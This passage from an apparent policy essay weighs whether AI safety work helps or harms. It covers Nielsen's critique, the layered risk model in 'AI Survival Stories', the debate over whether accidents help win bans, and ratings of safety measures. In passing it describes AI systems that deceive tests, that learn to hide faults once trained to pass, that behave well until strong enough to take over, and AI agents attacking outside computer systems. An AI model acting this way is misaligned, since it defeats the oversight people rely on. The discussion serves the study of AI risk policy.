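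But both companies went on developing AI while keeping those models off the market, and they had built the models without knowing how to make them safe enough to release. If alignment researchers stopped work, the companies might turn to cheaper methods that hide bad behaviour well enough to sell the product. People would then face both misaligned systems and Nielsen's recipes for ruin.

The argument also depends on how many organisations can build superintelligence. If many can, aligning each system to its owner leaves a world of heavily armed rivals, as Nielsen fears. If only one can, alignment prevents some disasters but gives that organisation enormous power. Both cases require institutions that alignment research does not provide. This is a good reason to put more effort into those institutions, but it does not show that alignment research does more harm than good.

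Nielsen raises an objection to his own argument. If someone had asked people in 5000 BCE to imagine everyone having a thousand times as much destructive power, they would have predicted ruin. Instead, societies developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. He accepts that better government helped a great deal, but thinks it is foolish to assume that government will improve quickly enough this time.

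He suggests choosing between projects by asking whether the work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds ability elsewhere in society, especially for governing and defence. He thinks the second is nearly always better at the margin. The test is useful but rough, because the same work can do both. A method for detecting deception can help a company get its product ready for sale, or help an outside auditor show that the product should not be on sale.

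### Making the race look responsible

Safety work may also change what people are willing to tolerate. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which would bring a dangerous system sooner. Nielsen thinks companies encourage the belief that alignment is the most important kind of safety work and tend to employ people who already hold it. A company can then point to its safety team as evidence that it should be allowed to continue. Amodei's case for keeping careful developers at the frontier is open to this criticism, since any company can describe itself as careful.

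For example, if legislators come to agree with Trump's adviser David Sacks that the voluntary White House Accord is an accomplishment in itself, the Accord will have made binding rules less likely.

Nobody has shown that companies' safety work had this effect, or that governments would have stepped in without it. Safety work also produces arguments for slowing down. The July letter from AI company employees, for example, carried weight because its signatories had inside knowledge of the systems.

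### Do people need accidents?

A ban on extremely powerful AI might need more public support than expert warnings can provide. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four layers of protection, all of which would have to fail for AI to destroy humanity. Scientists might never manage to build extremely powerful systems, or humanity might ban them. If people do build them, the systems might have no goal that requires destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any that have such a goal.

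According to the paper, accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban, so safety work that prevents accidents could make a ban less likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI. A more powerful system later gets past the technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned such systems in time.

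They illustrate the overall risk with several imaginary forecasters, two of whom appear in the table. Each percentage is the chance that a layer works if the layers above it have failed. The last row is an added calculation, based on the assumption that preventing accidents makes oversight ten percentage points more likely to work and a ban ten points less likely.

| | Forecaster who favours alignment | Forecaster who favours a ban |
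|---|---|---|
| Extremely powerful AI proves too hard to build | 10% | 5% |
| Humanity bans it | 20% | 30% |
| Its goals don't require destroying humanity | 50% | 20% |
| People detect and disable dangerous systems | 40% | 10% |
| **Chance that humanity is destroyed** | 21.6% | 47.9% |
| **The same, with accident prevention** | 20.3% | 48.6% |

Preventing accidents slightly helps in the first forecast and slightly harms in the second. In general, an even exchange of ten points does harm only if a ban was initially more than ten points likelier to work than oversight. The chance of alignment affects how much is at stake but not which choice is better, so a dispute with Svarc (2025) matters less here. *Defending Alignment* denies that the paper gives good reason to expect destructive conflict between powerful AI systems and people. If Svarc is right, the overall risk is lower, but the exchange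 between a ban and oversight is as good or bad as before.

Nobody knows how often accidents lead to bans, so nobody knows whether the exchange would be even. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that a useful accident would have to be large, clearly due to AI and hard to blame on a fault that developers could fix. They give two encouraging precedents. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island greatly held back nuclear power in the United States, although it injured nobody. But American utilities were cancelling reactors before the accident, so it explains only part of the decline. The paper also mentions that cars kill more than a million people a year and keep getting larger. A ban on powerful AI might have to last thousands of years, and none of the paper's precedents has influenced a technology for nearly that long.

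Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is acceptable to permit serious harm to win support for a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They also consider accidents an unreliable way to win that support. Companies will describe a small accident as a technical glitch, and a very large one may come too late. A system that intends to take over may behave well until it is strong enough to succeed, giving people no warning. In the climb argument, c may be close to zero even for people who would accept the deaths.

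Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the sense that matters morally. They want people to be ready to use an accident to change policy when one occurs. This position is much easier to defend, but it also removes most of the conflict with prevention, since people can try to stop every accident and still prepare for those they miss. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that prevention even helps, because people who did nothing to prevent an accident will not be convincing when they demand a ban afterwards.

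*AI Survival Stories* suggests that people who hope to use accidents for political effect may have reason to prefer making companies pay for harm afterwards over licensing their models in advance, because licensing prevents more accidents. A government that chose liability for that reason would accept avoidable deaths in exchange for an uncertain political effect.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on anger over lost jobs. If AI replaced workers quickly, labour movements might force governments to agree on a ban, so they suggest that people concerned about AI might temporarily support faster automation. They admit that mass unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power, give a larger number of skilled people a motive to misuse AI, and increase the risk of war. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that labour unrest, such as that of the Luddites, has usually delayed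 automation without stopping it. New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol, is a small exception. Unrest in one country would also do little to change policy in another, and AI becomes harder to remove as an economy grows more dependent on it.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on outside computer systems in 2026 was roughly the kind of warning these philosophers discuss. It helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, but it did not lead to a ban. Nobody had to withhold a safety measure to get that warning. The tests that found deception in GPT-6.1 Astra gave another warning without harming anyone, so safety researchers can supply some of the evidence that would otherwise have to come from accidents.

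### Which preparation carries which risk?

The ratings below are judgements of how likely each kind of preparation is to cause each kind of harm. They leave out the benefits, so a high rating alone is not a reason to stop the work.

| Kind of preparation | Postpones failure without preventing it | Makes AI more capable | Helps companies sell AI | Weakens support for limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
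| Training models to give answers people prefer | High | High | High | Medium |
| Filters against misuse | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Building AI systems to automate alignment research | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Tests for deception and other dangerous behaviour | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Voluntary safety standards | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Protecting models from theft | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
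| Defences outside AI companies, such as vaccines | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Ways to verify agreements and halt development | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Training models to please their users has the worst ratings because it makes them more useful and hides the faults that would otherwise be easiest to see. Christiano defends this training on the grounds that it leads to better methods, but that defence is weakest for refinements that only make a product more agreeable. The danger of automated alignment research is that agents that can do it can probably do capability research too. A developer could reduce that risk by reserving the agents for safety work, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would temporarily require.

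Verification and the ability to halt development have the best ratings because they don't require better models or make existing ones easier to sell. Governments that have these tools might still feel safer and let development run longer than they otherwise would, but they could then stop it without waiting for an accident.

The rating for tests depends on what happens after a model fails one. If the company trains the model until it passes and then releases it, the model may have learned to hide the fault, and the test becomes a step in bringing the product to market. If the company has to publish the failure and an outside body can block the model, the same test works as a warning and a limit.
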